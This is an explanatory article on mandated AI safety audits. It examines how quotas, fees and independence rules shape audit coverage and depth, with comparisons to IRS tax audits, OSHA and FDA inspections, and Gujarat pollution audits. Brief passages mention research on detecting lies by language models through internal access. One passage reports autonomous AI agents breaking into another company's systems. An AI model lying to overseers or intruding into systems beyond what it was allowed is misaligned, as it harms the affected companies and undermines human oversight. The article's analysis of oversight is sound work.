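# Mandated AI safety audits: how audit quotas, fees and independence rules decide which systems get examined

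## What a mandated audit is and how its effort gets divided

A mandated AI audit is a legally required examination of an AI developer, or of a system it has built, by an outside party. The United States has long required similar examinations of listed companies' accounts, children's products and food sold as organic. Requirements for AI and online platforms are recent. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to be audited at least once a year, according to the official summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require yearly audits of the largest developers of general-purpose AI models from January 2028. The governor signed it on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

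In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate that the specialised workforce for this work is a few hundred full-time staff. Time that an auditor spends on one company is unavailable to others, so the rules on how many audits are required, who does them and who pays strongly influence which systems get examined and how thoroughly.

### Audits, evaluations and inspections

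An audit compares what a company or product does with what others may fairly expect of it. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed audit schemes across US industries, defines auditing as checking performance against clearly stated expectations, standards and claims, as one part of holding a company to account. Brundage and colleagues add that the auditor must be qualified and work systematically from evidence. In their definition, the auditor examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and gives assurance that the organisation meets a standard or that its information is accurate.

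In an audit, an auditor judges whether a developer has met a standard, for example whether it ran the tests it committed to in its own safety framework and acted on the results. A model evaluation measures something, such as how often a model gives useful help with a cyberattack, and can produce a number without a verdict. The auditor may well repeat some of these measurements to reach a judgement, so audits often include evaluations, but evaluations do not replace audits.

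Auditors conventionally classify audits by who performs them. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. In a second-party audit, a customer or a firm the customer hires examines them, usually to check that the company is meeting the terms of a contract. A third-party audit is done by someone ostensibly independent of both. In a government inspection, the state acts as the third party, and a public agency chooses the auditor, typically from its own staff, and pays for the audit. Raji and colleagues place inspections at one end of the range of third-party audits and audits by company-hired auditors at the other. They warn that a third-party audit may in practice be no different from a first-party audit if the company picks the auditor, pays the fee, and decides the scope and access, and if the findings have few consequences.

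### The choices in every mandate

Anyone drafting an audit law has to decide whom it covers, how often audits take place, who picks the auditor, who pays, and what counts as a finished audit. Existing US schemes combine these choices in quite different ways, according to Raji and colleagues' classification.

| US scheme | How targets are selected | Who picks and pays the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes | Every home, repeatedly | Regulator |
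| Drugs already on the market | By risk and by complaint | Regulator |
| Company accounts | Every company, repeatedly | Company |
| Medical Device Single Audit Program | By risk | Company |
| Telecommunications equipment already on the market | At random | Company |

Whether an AI developer must be audited usually depends on a threshold. The Illinois Act applies its audit duty to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the preceding year. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define the frontier by capability, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. They concede that thresholds based on computing power or revenue are easier to administer and more predictable for companies, but say these thresholds become less closely tied to actual risk over time. For instance,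 the computing used in a model's initial training has become a worse guide to risk as developers put more of it into later training and into running the finished model.

Annual audits are common, but they fit AI awkwardly because a developer can change a model, the software around it or its safeguards at any time. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose combining periodic deep reviews with reviews after major releases or incidents, plus automated monitoring in between. Each addition would take up more time from the same small pool of auditors.

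In both Illinois and the EU, the audited company pays for the audit. The Illinois General Assembly also lets the developer choose its auditor, but forbids either side to hold a financial interest in the other or to make any payment conditional on the result.

The definition of a finished audit sets the minimum an auditor must deliver. The recitals to the EU's audit regulation treat an audit as finished once there is both an assessment and a written report. In Illinois, the lead auditor must sign the report, which must cover, among other things, whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has deviated, how its internal controls work and what methods the auditor used. The Illinois Act calls for work consistent with generally accepted auditing standards, which are still new in this field, but it sets no minimum number of days or tests.

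### Coverage and depth

Coverage is which companies and systems auditors examine, and depth is how much effort, access and testing go into each examination. When the number of auditors is fixed, increasing one reduces the other.

Brundage and colleagues sort audits by depth into four assurance levels. At the lowest, which they describe as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest, the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and they consider the top two not yet feasible. Each level costs more than the one below it. Auditors could not meet the demand if every frontier developer asked for the highest levels at once, but Brundage and colleagues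 think broad coverage at the lower levels is achievable.

Auditor-days are a convenient but crude measure of an audit's depth. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used small neural networks to simulate auditors. They jointly varied the auditor's access to the model's internal workings, the number of queries it could make and the size of its network, and looked for combinations that gave equally good audits.

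The answer depended on the task. Extra queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Access was decisive for detecting a developer passing off the model's response to one input as its response to another. For catching lies by large language models, seeing one internal layer brought most of the benefit. In some cases an auditor could make up for missing access with more data or computing. These are laboratory results, and for two of the three tasks the audited models were small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, so the rates at which one resource replaced another will not carry over to a real developer. The results do suggest that a law could require many auditor-days and still produce a weak audit if the auditor lacked the one resource needed to answer the question.

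### When an inspecting body has a quota

A preference for cheap work affects which systems get audited in one kind of regime and how thoroughly they are audited in another. In a quota regime, an inspecting body must complete a set number of audits and chooses which systems to audit. Systems that are cheap to audit help it meet the quota, so they crowd out expensive ones.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. An inspecting body has 1,000 auditor-days to divide between 40 simple systems and 4 frontier developers. Auditing a simple system takes 20 days and averts 1 unit of harm, while auditing a frontier developer takes 250 days and averts 25 units. Frontier audits therefore avert twice as much harm per day (0.1 units against 0.05), so a body free to choose would spend all its time on the 4 frontier developers and avert 100 units. The table shows this plan and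 the alternatives, with leftover days going to as many simple systems as will fit.

| Frontier audits | Simple audits | Total audits | Units of harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 100 |
| 3 | 12 | 15 | 87 |
| 2 | 25 | 27 | 75 |
| 1 | 37 | 38 | 62 |
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Now suppose the law requires 30 audits. The plans with two or more frontier audits fall short of that number. The best remaining plan audits 1 frontier developer and 37 simple systems. It averts 62 units of harm, 38 fewer than without the quota, with the same staff working almost the same number of days. An agency that cared only about the number of audits would audit all 40 simple systems and avert 40 units. It would have 200 days left over, too few for even one frontier audit.

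The quota favors simple systems because it counts a 250-day frontier audit and a 20-day simple audit as one each. If a frontier audit counts as 12.5 simple ones, to match the ratio of days, the 4 frontier audits earn 50 points, well above a quota of 30. A day of work then earns the same credit on any system, so inspectors can choose systems by their potential harm. The weights need updating when audit lengths change. If frontier audits grew to 400 days but still counted as 12.5, a day on a simple system would again earn more credit, and the bias toward simple systems would return.

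### When each company hires its auditor

In a hired-auditor regime, the law specifies which companies must be audited, and each company must find an auditor. Nobody can drop a frontier developer from the list, so coverage can be complete on paper. The preference for cheap work instead affects how deep each audit goes, what range of questions it covers, and which clients an auditor accepts.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each frontier developer pays a flat fee of $1 million and that a day of audit work costs the auditor $4,000. A 250-day audit costs $1 million and leaves no profit, while a 100-day audit costs $400,000 and leaves a profit of $600,000. Each day the auditor cuts adds $4,000 to its profit, and the fee gives it no incentive to do more work.

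Auditing four developers for 100 days each would produce as many signed reports as auditing them for 250 days each. If harm averted rose in proportion to the days spent, each audit would avert 10 units instead of 25, for a total of 40. That equals the worst row of the quota table, even though every frontier developer would be audited. Assuming proportionality probably overstates the loss, since auditors may well find the most glaring problems in the first weeks, but the shorter audits would clearly avert less harm, and a count of completed audits would not show this.

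An auditor can also save time by covering fewer questions. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the two sides had agreed on seven questions in advance, the investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. No law required the investigation, so it was not a mandated audit, but it shows that many limits besides the number of days affect how deep an investigation can go.

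An auditor's choice of clients is harder to observe. Suppose two developers each offer $1 million for an audit. One has orderly records and needs 150 days of work, while the other has a sprawling operation and needs 250. The auditor would earn a profit of $400,000 from the first and nothing from the second. If auditors are scarce, the developer that most needs scrutiny may be the last to find one willing to do the job properly, and so the most likely to settle for one who will do it quickly. A fee that adjusts to cost and risk would weaken the incentive to prefer orderly clients.

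Companies can also engage in opinion shopping, which means looking for the auditor most likely to give a favourable result. Raji and colleagues cite evidence of this from car inspections, where owners who could choose their own inspectors favoured lenient ones. A ban on result-based pay, like the one in Illinois, stops a developer from paying for a particular verdict, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year.

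Brundage and colleagues see a related tension in where a law sets its threshold. A broader law creates demand for audits and encourages new auditors to enter the field, but it also increases the temptation to produce low-quality audits in bulk.

### Random samples and selection by risk

When auditors cannot examine everything, they can pick at random. Let f be the share of items that are faulty. One random item is sound with probability 1 − f, and n independent draws are all sound with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one fault is therefore

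1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 10% of items are faulty, 22 audits have a 1 − 0.9^22, or about 90%, chance of finding at least one faulty item. If 5% are faulty, the chance falls to about 68%, and it takes 45 audits to get back to 90%.

The formula assumes that an audit never misses a fault it meets. If 10% of items are faulty but each audit is shallow and catches only half of the faults, the effective share is 5%, and the chance again falls from 90% to 68%. Shallow audits thus undo some of the benefit of wide coverage. The formula is also most accurate for large populations. In a group of 40 systems with 4 faulty ones, 22 different systems drawn at random have about a 97% chance of including at least one faulty system, because each sound system leaves the pool once examined. With only four frontier developers, there is little point in sampling among companies, so the sampling takes place inside each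 audit.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that kind of internal sampling. Auditors would pick pieces of a developer's research, much of which AI systems now do, and question the responsible staff to see whether they understand it. If 25% of the pieces would fail, 17 random audits in a three-month period give a 99% chance of catching at least one failure, which is enough to trigger closer scrutiny. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. A tight budget can't cover that many, so the proposal relies on warning signs when failures are rare.

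Risk-based selection means choosing targets by expected harm instead of by a fixed schedule or at random. The quota example uses a simple version, which ranks targets by harm averted per auditor-day and works down the list. Many audit schemes examine every target, but Raji and colleagues argue that where resources are too scarce for that, signals of risk or complaints from the public can direct attention to where it matters most. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, collects reports of adverse events and takes a second look at products that attract repeated complaints. One study of nursing homes found that complaints predicted how a home would fare at later inspections.

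In the quota example, the harm figures were given. Real inspectors have to estimate them, and complaints are a skewed source. Residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods, for instance, are less likely to report problems with their streets to the city. Raji and colleagues describe a further problem specific to AI. Organisations often do not disclose that they use an algorithm, so the people it harms may not know what to complain about. They propose a national incident database, with corrections for unequal reporting.

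Mixing methods covers some of these gaps. Bodkin and colleagues let auditors spend most of their budget following warning signs, but want a portion of audits to be chosen at random and not cancelled after a first look. Random audits show whether the failure rate is rising or falling, which a sample of suspicious cases cannot do, and they cover work that no warning sign flagged.

### Deterrence, reputation, liability and learning

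In the quota example, an audit helps only where it takes place, but in practice the prospect of an audit may change behaviour beforehand. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients found the wards cleaner during periods when inspections took place. Such deterrence favours wide coverage and could reverse the ranking. Suppose the likelihood of an audit led the owner of each of the 40 simple systems to avert one more unit of harm, with no change at the frontier developers. The plan with 37 simple audits would then avert 102 units, against 100 for the plan that ignores simple systems. However, the hospital improvement coincided with the inspections, so this kind of effect may not last after an audit ends.

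Reputation complicates the flat-fee example. An auditor known for thorough work should be worth more to insurers and investors, who lose money when a report is wrong, but clients may prefer one known to be lenient. In car emissions testing, owners were markedly less likely to return to stations that had failed their cars. Whether an auditor earns more from a reputation for thoroughness or for leniency depends largely on who picks the auditor.

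Liability can make a shallow audit expensive for the auditor. In the flat-fee example, the auditor gains $600,000 by cutting 150 days. If the shorter audit raised the auditor's chance of having to pay $20 million in damages by 3 percentage points, the expected cost would also be $600,000, cancelling the gain. Liability also affects the buyers of AI systems. Brundage and colleagues argue that a credible audit helps buyers show they took reasonable care if harm follows, which gives them a reason to ask for better audits than the law requires.

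An audit can also have benefits beyond preventing harm at one company. Auditors who work with several developers can compare them, spot shared weaknesses and pass on good safeguards. Their findings about the most advanced systems can also help others prepare for risks that weaker models will pose later. Auditors who return to the same client learn more about it, but familiarity can make them less strict. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, which Raji and colleagues cite, inspectors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before.

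## Tax audits and safety inspections in the United States

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, audits taxpayers with its own staff. Taxpayers neither choose nor pay their auditors, so any pressure to do low-effort audits has to come from the agency's own budget, staffing and performance targets. The IRS also records the hours its staff spend on each audit and the money it brings in, which has let economists measure the costs and revenue from auditing different taxpayers.

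### Letter audits and in-person audits

According to Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, about 40% or more of the IRS's recent audits of individuals were of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit. The credit tops up the earnings of low- and middle-income workers, and the government pays it out even when it exceeds the tax they owe. For tax year 2014, the IRS conducted 94% of these audits by letter.

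In a letter audit, an examiner at a central office asks the claimant for documents on a few points, often whether a child lived with the claimant for more than half the year. The examiner needs no accounting skills. If the claimant does not reply by the deadline, the IRS generally disallows the claim. In about two-thirds of tax-credit audits, it has not yet paid the refund, so it keeps the money if it disallows the claim. A wealthy filer's return usually needs a revenue agent, the most highly trained kind of IRS auditor. The agent works at the taxpayer's place of business and may have to work through partnerships or offshore transactions with help from engineers, economists or appraisers.

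In a 2019 report to Congress, the IRS said that the average audit of a tax-credit claim took 5 hours, while audits of people with incomes of $10 million or more took between 61 and 251 hours, about 12 to 50 times as long.

How much more one kind of audit costs than another depends on which costs one counts. The IRS put the cost of a letter audit at about $150. Elzayn and colleagues count only the pay of employees who worked directly on the case, which gives $23 for a tax-credit return with little business income and $370 for one with substantial business income. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) adds management, buildings, computers and the cost of collecting the debt. With these included, the average letter audit costs $564, the average in-person audit $6,418, and an in-person audit of someone in the top 0.1% of incomes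 $15,170.

The IRS wrote the 2019 report in response to Senator Ron Wyden, who had asked why it audited so many low-income taxpayers. The agency said that auditing earned income tax credit claims by mail was the most efficient use of its examination staff. It argued that it could not move those examiners to complex audits because they lacked the training to examine a wealthy filer's return, and that revenue agents needed at least two to three years of experience on the job. It also wanted to conduct audits at every income level, and noted that in fiscal 2018 it had covered 8.1% of returns with incomes of $10 million or more, compared with 1.2% of returns claiming the credit. The IRS said it would need money from Congress to hire and train agents if it was to audit more high-income taxpayers. Wyden called the policy grossly unfair and asked for a plan to audit high-income taxpayers at least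 as often as people who claim the credit.

As money ran short, the IRS completed fewer audits of the highest earners but slightly more tax-credit audits, according to its own figures. Between fiscal 2010 and April 2019, it lost 16% of its examiners who audit by mail, 24% of its revenue agents and 59% of the staff who audit people in IRS offices. From fiscal 2017 to fiscal 2018, completed audits of people with incomes of $10 million or more fell from 3,068 to 1,903, while completed tax-credit audits rose from 326,503 to 330,461. Slow cases may account for part of the drop, since 5,220 audits in this income group were still open at the end of fiscal 2018.

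The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Tax Compliance* (2022) that the audit rate for incomes of $1 million or more fell by 75% between fiscal 2015 and fiscal 2019, while the rate for lower-income people who claim the earned income tax credit fell by 33%. IRS officials told GAO that audits of lower-income taxpayers were more automated, so the IRS could continue them with fewer staff.

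This is direct evidence that an understaffed public inspector keeps up its cheap audits, but it does not show why. The Washington Times (2022) reported that researchers at TRAC, a data centre at Syracuse University, accused the IRS of padding its audit numbers. The counts in TRAC's *IRS Audits Poorest Families at Five Times the Rate for Everyone Else* imply that in fiscal 2021 the lowest-income workers with the earned income tax credit filed 15% of individual returns and faced 47% of the audits. The IRS planned for about 300,000 tax-credit audits a year, a round number that looks much like a volume target.

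Other pressures favored the same result, however. Elzayn and colleagues trace the high audit rate to a 1997 deal in which House Republicans and the Clinton administration preserved funding for the credit in exchange for tougher enforcement. A shortage of revenue agents would have produced much the same pattern even if nobody at the IRS had cared about the count.

### What the selection model predicts

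The focus on wrongly claimed credits also affected which claimants the IRS audited. Elzayn and colleagues examined about 148 million returns for tax year 2014 and the 780,627 regular audits of them. They also used 71,878 audits of randomly chosen returns from 2010 to 2014, because regular audits reveal errors only on returns that the agency has already selected.

The IRS does not record race. The researchers therefore used each filer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability b that the filer was Black. Let B be 1 for a Black filer and 0 for anyone else, and let Y be 1 if the IRS audited the return. The quantity of interest, D, is the audit rate for Black filers minus the rate for everyone else. One estimate of it, Dp, compares two weighted averages of Y, with each return weighted by b in the first and by 1 − b in the second. Another, Dl, is the slope of a regression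 of Y on b. In large samples,

Dp = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

Dl = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b).

The covariance in the first line is positive if the IRS audits Black filers more often than other filers with the same estimated probability of being Black. The covariance in the second line is positive if, among filers of the same race, the IRS audits those with a higher estimated probability more often. When both are positive, Dp is too low and Dl is too high, so the true gap lies between them. The researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which state race, and found that both covariances were positive.

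Within these bounds, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The difference was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points, when the overall audit rate was 0.54%. Much of it arose among people who claimed the credit, where Black claimants were audited at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. Software selected most of these returns without using race. The gap remained between Black and other claimants with similar amounts of unreported tax.

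The agency's main programme for selecting these returns looks for credits that people should not have received. To test whether that aim produced the gap, Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate other selection rules. Each rule selects about 1.45% of claimants for audit, the same share as the IRS did, starting with the highest-ranked returns. Some rules rank returns by the true amount of error, which no agency could know in advance, and others by a machine-learning prediction of it.

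| How returns are ranked | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Wrongly claimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Wrongly claimed credits, true amount | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| All unreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| All unreported tax, true amount | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Ranking returns by predicted wrongly claimed credits comes close to reproducing what the IRS did, while ranking them by all unreported tax reverses the gap between Black and non-Black taxpayers. Some claimants have substantial business income but report so little of it that they appear to qualify for the credit. They owe the most and are disproportionately non-Black, but ranking by credits alone places them low because the credit is a small part of what they owe. Mistakes about which children a person may claim lead to large credit adjustments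 and are more common on Black taxpayers' returns. Elzayn and colleagues suspect that lower marriage rates contribute, along with rules that stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child. Prediction errors appear to widen the gap further, since ranking by predicted amounts of wrongly claimed credit produces a larger gap than ranking by the true amounts.

The choice of what to predict also affected the cost of audits. Moving from credits to all unreported tax would raise the share of selected returns with substantial business income from 3% to 93%, and would make the audits almost ten times as expensive. The average audit would find $10,164 of unreported tax instead of $5,952. Elzayn and colleagues conclude that the extra tax found would substantially exceed the extra cost, though they expect that the IRS would have to conduct fewer audits in the short term. The case is less clear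 for an agency with a fixed budget, because it would replace many cheap audits with a few that each find, on average, less than twice as much tax.

### Revenue per dollar of audit cost

Boning and colleagues studied about 710,000 in-person audits of individual returns for tax years 2010 to 2014. Wages for auditors' enforcement hours made up only about a fifth of the total cost, so earlier studies that ignored most overheads had greatly underestimated the cost of audits. The table gives costs and the revenue from each dollar spent.

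| Income group | Average cost per audit | Revenue per $1, average audit | Revenue per $1, additional audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | $5,218 | $0.96 | $1.31 |
| 90th to 99th percentile | $6,863 | $2.18 | $2.99 |
| Top 1% | $11,382 | $4.25 | $5.82 |
| Top 0.1% | $15,170 | $6.29 | $8.62 |

Additional audits return more for their cost than average ones because about 27% of total costs, such as headquarters, would not grow with the number of audits. Boning and colleagues tested whether additional audits would find less, as they would if the IRS took the best cases first. Revenue per audit barely changed as the audit rate fell by 40% over those five tax years, which suggests that the audits the IRS dropped were about as productive as the ones it kept. The cuts to in-person audits were also spread fairly evenly across income groups, so the IRS does not seem to have favoured people who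 were cheap to audit within this type of audit during those years.

An audit also raises the tax a person pays in later years. Boning and colleagues compared people the IRS had randomly picked for audit with similar people it had not picked. The audited group paid more tax for at least 14 years, and the additional payments were worth 3.2 times the revenue from the audit itself. With these payments included, an extra dollar spent on audits returns about $5 in the bottom half of incomes and more than $12 between the 90th and 99th percentiles. The estimates for the top 1% are too imprecise to be of much use. Audits take taxpayers' time as well as their money. Boning and colleagues estimate that raising a net dollar through extra audits imposes a welfare cost of $1.40 in the bottom half and $1.13 in the 90th to 99th percentiles.

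There is nevertheless a reasonable case for cheap audits. The average letter audit brought in $1,204 and cost $564, a return of about $2.13 per dollar spent, almost the same as the $2.17 for the average in-person audit. In-person audits of people in the bottom half of incomes did not cover their costs, so letter audits are efficient because of the method, not the low incomes of the people who receive them. GAO also found that audits of people with the credit produced more recommended tax per hour than audits of any income group except the highest.

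Part of that hourly yield comes from people who never reply. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Audits of EITC Returns*, the IRS can then keep the disputed money with less staff time than a completed audit would take. Some of these people may be eligible, as Elzayn and colleagues note, but a measure of tax per hour still counts their cases as successes. They also note that audits can discourage people from claiming benefits they are entitled to.

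Cheap audits also reach more people. The tax-credit audits of fiscal 2018 covered about 1 in 80 claimants and, at 5 hours each, took roughly 1.65 million hours. If staff were interchangeable, the same hours would have covered between 6,600 and 27,000 audits of people with incomes of $10 million or more, a group that filed only 23,450 returns. Moving all of that effort to the highest earners would leave millions of claimants with no prospect of an audit, and some might well become less careful. The 3.2 multiplier does not measure that effect, because it covers only changes among people whom the IRS audited. It also comes from random, intensive audits of whole returns, and a letter about one child may change behaviour much less. On revenue alone, the evidence favours shifting some effort towards the top of the income range, where the average in-person audit returned two to three times as much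 per dollar as a letter audit, but not abandoning letter audits.

### Changes at the tax agency

The US Treasury had already required the IRS to audit 8% of high-income individuals, a target that protected expensive audits. In July 2020 the agency began a project to find returns with incomes of $10 million or more to examine. Such a quota works against the bias in the earlier example because cheap audits of other people do not count towards it. It sets no minimum depth, though, so the agency could still meet it with shorter examinations.

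Daniel Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, wrote to Senator Wyden that the agency was deeply concerned by the findings on race and was studying the causes. In September 2023 the IRS (2023) announced a further change in response to the findings. It would substantially reduce the number of letter audits focused on certain refundable credits, including the Earned Income Tax Credit, in fiscal 2024. It was also using new money from the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 to expand enforcement against large corporations.

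The IRS lost roughly a quarter of its workforce in 2025, and replacements for experienced revenue agents take years to train. The effect on audit rates will take years to measure because the IRS can generally open an audit up to three years after a taxpayer files. The final audit rate for returns filed in 2026, for example, will not be known until about 2029.

### Weighted counts of workplace inspections

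The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets yearly inspection goals. Until 2015, it counted every inspection equally towards those goals. An inspector may need only a few hours to check a small building site for fall hazards, but months to examine how a refinery controls its chemical processes. Counting them equally therefore favoured inspecting building sites, as in the quota example.

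In October 2015 OSHA began counting enforcement units instead. An ordinary inspection was worth 1 unit, and the most demanding, such as chemical process safety inspections, were worth 7 or 8. The weights mainly reflected how long each kind of inspection takes.

OSHA revised the system in October 2019 so that the weights no longer reflected time alone. The highest weight became 7, and inspections for the leading causes of death in construction, such as falls and electrocution, earned more than 1 unit even when they were short. This ties the credit more closely to the harm an inspection might prevent. It also gives offices a new reason to choose quick visits, because a short inspection for fall hazards now earns more units per hour.

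Federal inspections fell from about 36,000 in fiscal 2015 to about 32,000 in fiscal 2016, the first year of weighting. The drop could have come from offices taking on longer cases or from a loss of staff. The totals also cannot show whether the longer inspections prevented more injuries.

### The two-year rule for drug plants

A legal minimum that covers only some sites can also steer inspectors towards those that are cheaper to inspect. US law used to require the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to inspect every domestic drug plant at least once every two years, but it set no minimum for foreign plants that supplied the US market. Foreign inspections were also harder to arrange and more expensive, because of travel and translation. The FDA therefore had to inspect domestic plants with clean records every two years, but had no such obligation for foreign plants with poor records.

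In 2012 Congress replaced the two-year rule with a risk-based schedule for drug plants at home and abroad. Among other factors, the FDA must weigh a plant's record of compliance and recalls, the inherent danger of its drugs and whether it has been inspected in the past four years. By the mid-2010s the agency was inspecting more drug plants abroad than in the United States. The new schedule was probably only part of the reason, since the same act introduced fees on makers of generic drugs that helped pay for overseas inspections.

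## Two experiments on factory pollution checks in Gujarat

OSHA and the FDA changed their inspection rules nationwide, which left no comparison group under the old rules. Between 2009 and 2011, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran two randomised experiments, each with a comparison group, with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. In the audit experiment, they changed who chose and paid the factories' private auditors, and added checks on the auditors' work. In the inspection experiment, they more than doubled government inspections at some factories, chosen at random.

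### Private auditors and their fees

Gujarat has about 5% of India's population but produces about 19% of its manufacturing output and contains three of its five most polluted rivers, according to *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, oversees about 20,000 plants. In 1996, when the board's inspections seemed to be failing, the High Court of Gujarat introduced a yearly audit for plants with a high potential for pollution. Each plant had to choose and pay an outside auditor.

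An audit consists of three visits a year, each lasting about a day. The auditors look at how the plant manages its waste, sample its waste water and chimney gases, and send a report to the plant and the board by 15 February of the following year. The most polluting plants must use an engineering college or a similar institution. Less polluting plants hire private firms, and the audit experiment covered only this second group.

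The court tried to protect the quality of audits. A team must have four members with suitable degrees and must renew its certificate every two years. It may audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board can strike off auditors who file inaccurate reports. Unlike an audit quota, the limit of 15 caps the number of audits to leave time for each. Three one-day visits to 15 plants take only 45 days in the field, so a team had plenty of time for careful work, but the cap did not make plants pay for it.

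Auditors and plants told Duflo and colleagues that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or roughly $210 to $320 at the time. Plants that stayed in the old system and reported a payment paid about 24,000 rupees on average. Using the board's charges for taking and analysing samples, the researchers estimated that a thorough audit cost 20,000 to 40,000 rupees, with textile plants, which made up most of the sample, at the top of that range. Competition had driven the fee below the cost of a thorough audit, so many auditors had probably skipped some of the required tests. Several of the most reputable auditors had cut back their auditing or left it for consulting because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

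Nobody involved thought the system worked. The board considered the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement, so its reviews were mostly a formality. Factory owners sued to overturn the audit requirement because the board did not act on the reports, but they lost. Roughly three in ten plants submitted no report in each year of the experiment, and many of them went unpunished.

### Assigned auditors, a common fund and back-checks

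The audit experiment covered 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for a reformed audit in 2009 and 2010. The other 240 continued to hire their own auditors.

At the start of each year, the researchers invited every certified private auditor to apply to do the reformed audits. More applied than the plants required, and the researchers allocated plants among them at random, in proportion to how many certified teams each firm had. In the first year, every auditor received 45,000 rupees per audit from a common fund, slightly more than the estimated average cost of a proper audit. The money came from research grants, so the experiment did not test whether plants would pay into such a fund.

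Staff from engineering colleges then back-checked a random 20% of the visits, usually within about a week. Auditors knew that any visit could be back-checked, but not which ones would be. In 2009 the researchers announced no penalty for inaccurate readings. In 2010 they ranked the auditors by accuracy and paid the top third 52,500 rupees per audit, the middle third 40,000 and the bottom third 35,000.

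With 20% of visits back-checked, an auditor might get away with inventing one reading but not with doing so routinely, because auditors made many visits. The three visits to a single plant had a 49% chance of at least one back-check. A team with 15 such plants would make 45 visits and could expect about nine back-checks, with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of having none.

### Readings just under the legal limit

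Usually no one can tell how truthful auditors are, because no one else measures the same thing at the same time. According to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary from the research network that took part in the study, back-checkers used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors. After a year, they also took measurements at the plants that still hired their own auditors, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with actual pollution under both systems.

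The comparison was clearest for suspended particulate matter, the fine dust from a boiler chimney. The table shows how many readings fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| Audit system | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Back-check readings just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plant hires the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed audit | 39% | 14% |

Auditors hired by the plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. The auditors' readings clustered in a narrow band just below the limit, but the back-checks found few plants there, which rules out the explanation that plants had cleaned up just enough to comply. Emissions vary from day to day, so two honest measurements can differ, but chance variation would not cluster one set of readings just below the limit.

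Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. Under the reformed system, this share was 23 percentage points lower, a fall of about 80%. But auditors in the reformed system still reported far more readings just under the limit than the back-checkers found.

### Lower emissions at the dirtiest plants

In 2011, about six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Plants with reformed audits polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, where one standard deviation is a typical spread between plants' readings. Their waste water had an average biochemical oxygen demand (a measure of organic pollution) of about 150 milligrams per litre, compared with about 300 at the other plants. Their particulates averaged under 200 parts per million, still above the limit of 150, compared with over 250 at the other plants.

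The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction. J-PAL attributes this to the board reserving its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant, for readings far above the limit. Honest reports therefore raised the risk of these penalties most for extreme polluters.

This pattern makes the reform look much weaker if one counts only compliant readings. The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) gives the share of readings below various multiples of the limit. Without the reform or extra inspections, about 61% of readings were within the limit. The audit reform raised this share by about 3 percentage points, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The share below ten times the limit rose by about 1.7 points from 97.5%, an increase a little less likely to be due to chance. Some very dirty plants had become less dirty but were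 still breaking the law. A regulator that judged audits by the number of compliant companies would have missed most of the benefit.

The reform was cheap compared with the estimated harm it prevented. Duflo and colleagues estimated that proper audits cost an additional $400 or so per plant per year, and back-checks another $180. They valued the lower emissions at $7,275 per plant, using the taxes that China and Colombia charge on the same pollutants. They do not rely heavily on this comparison, because what people in Gujarat would pay for cleaner air and water is unknown, and the survey measured the plants' spending on pollution control too imprecisely to show how much it had risen. They therefore could not rule out that the reform left society no better off.

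### How far the parts of the reform can be separated

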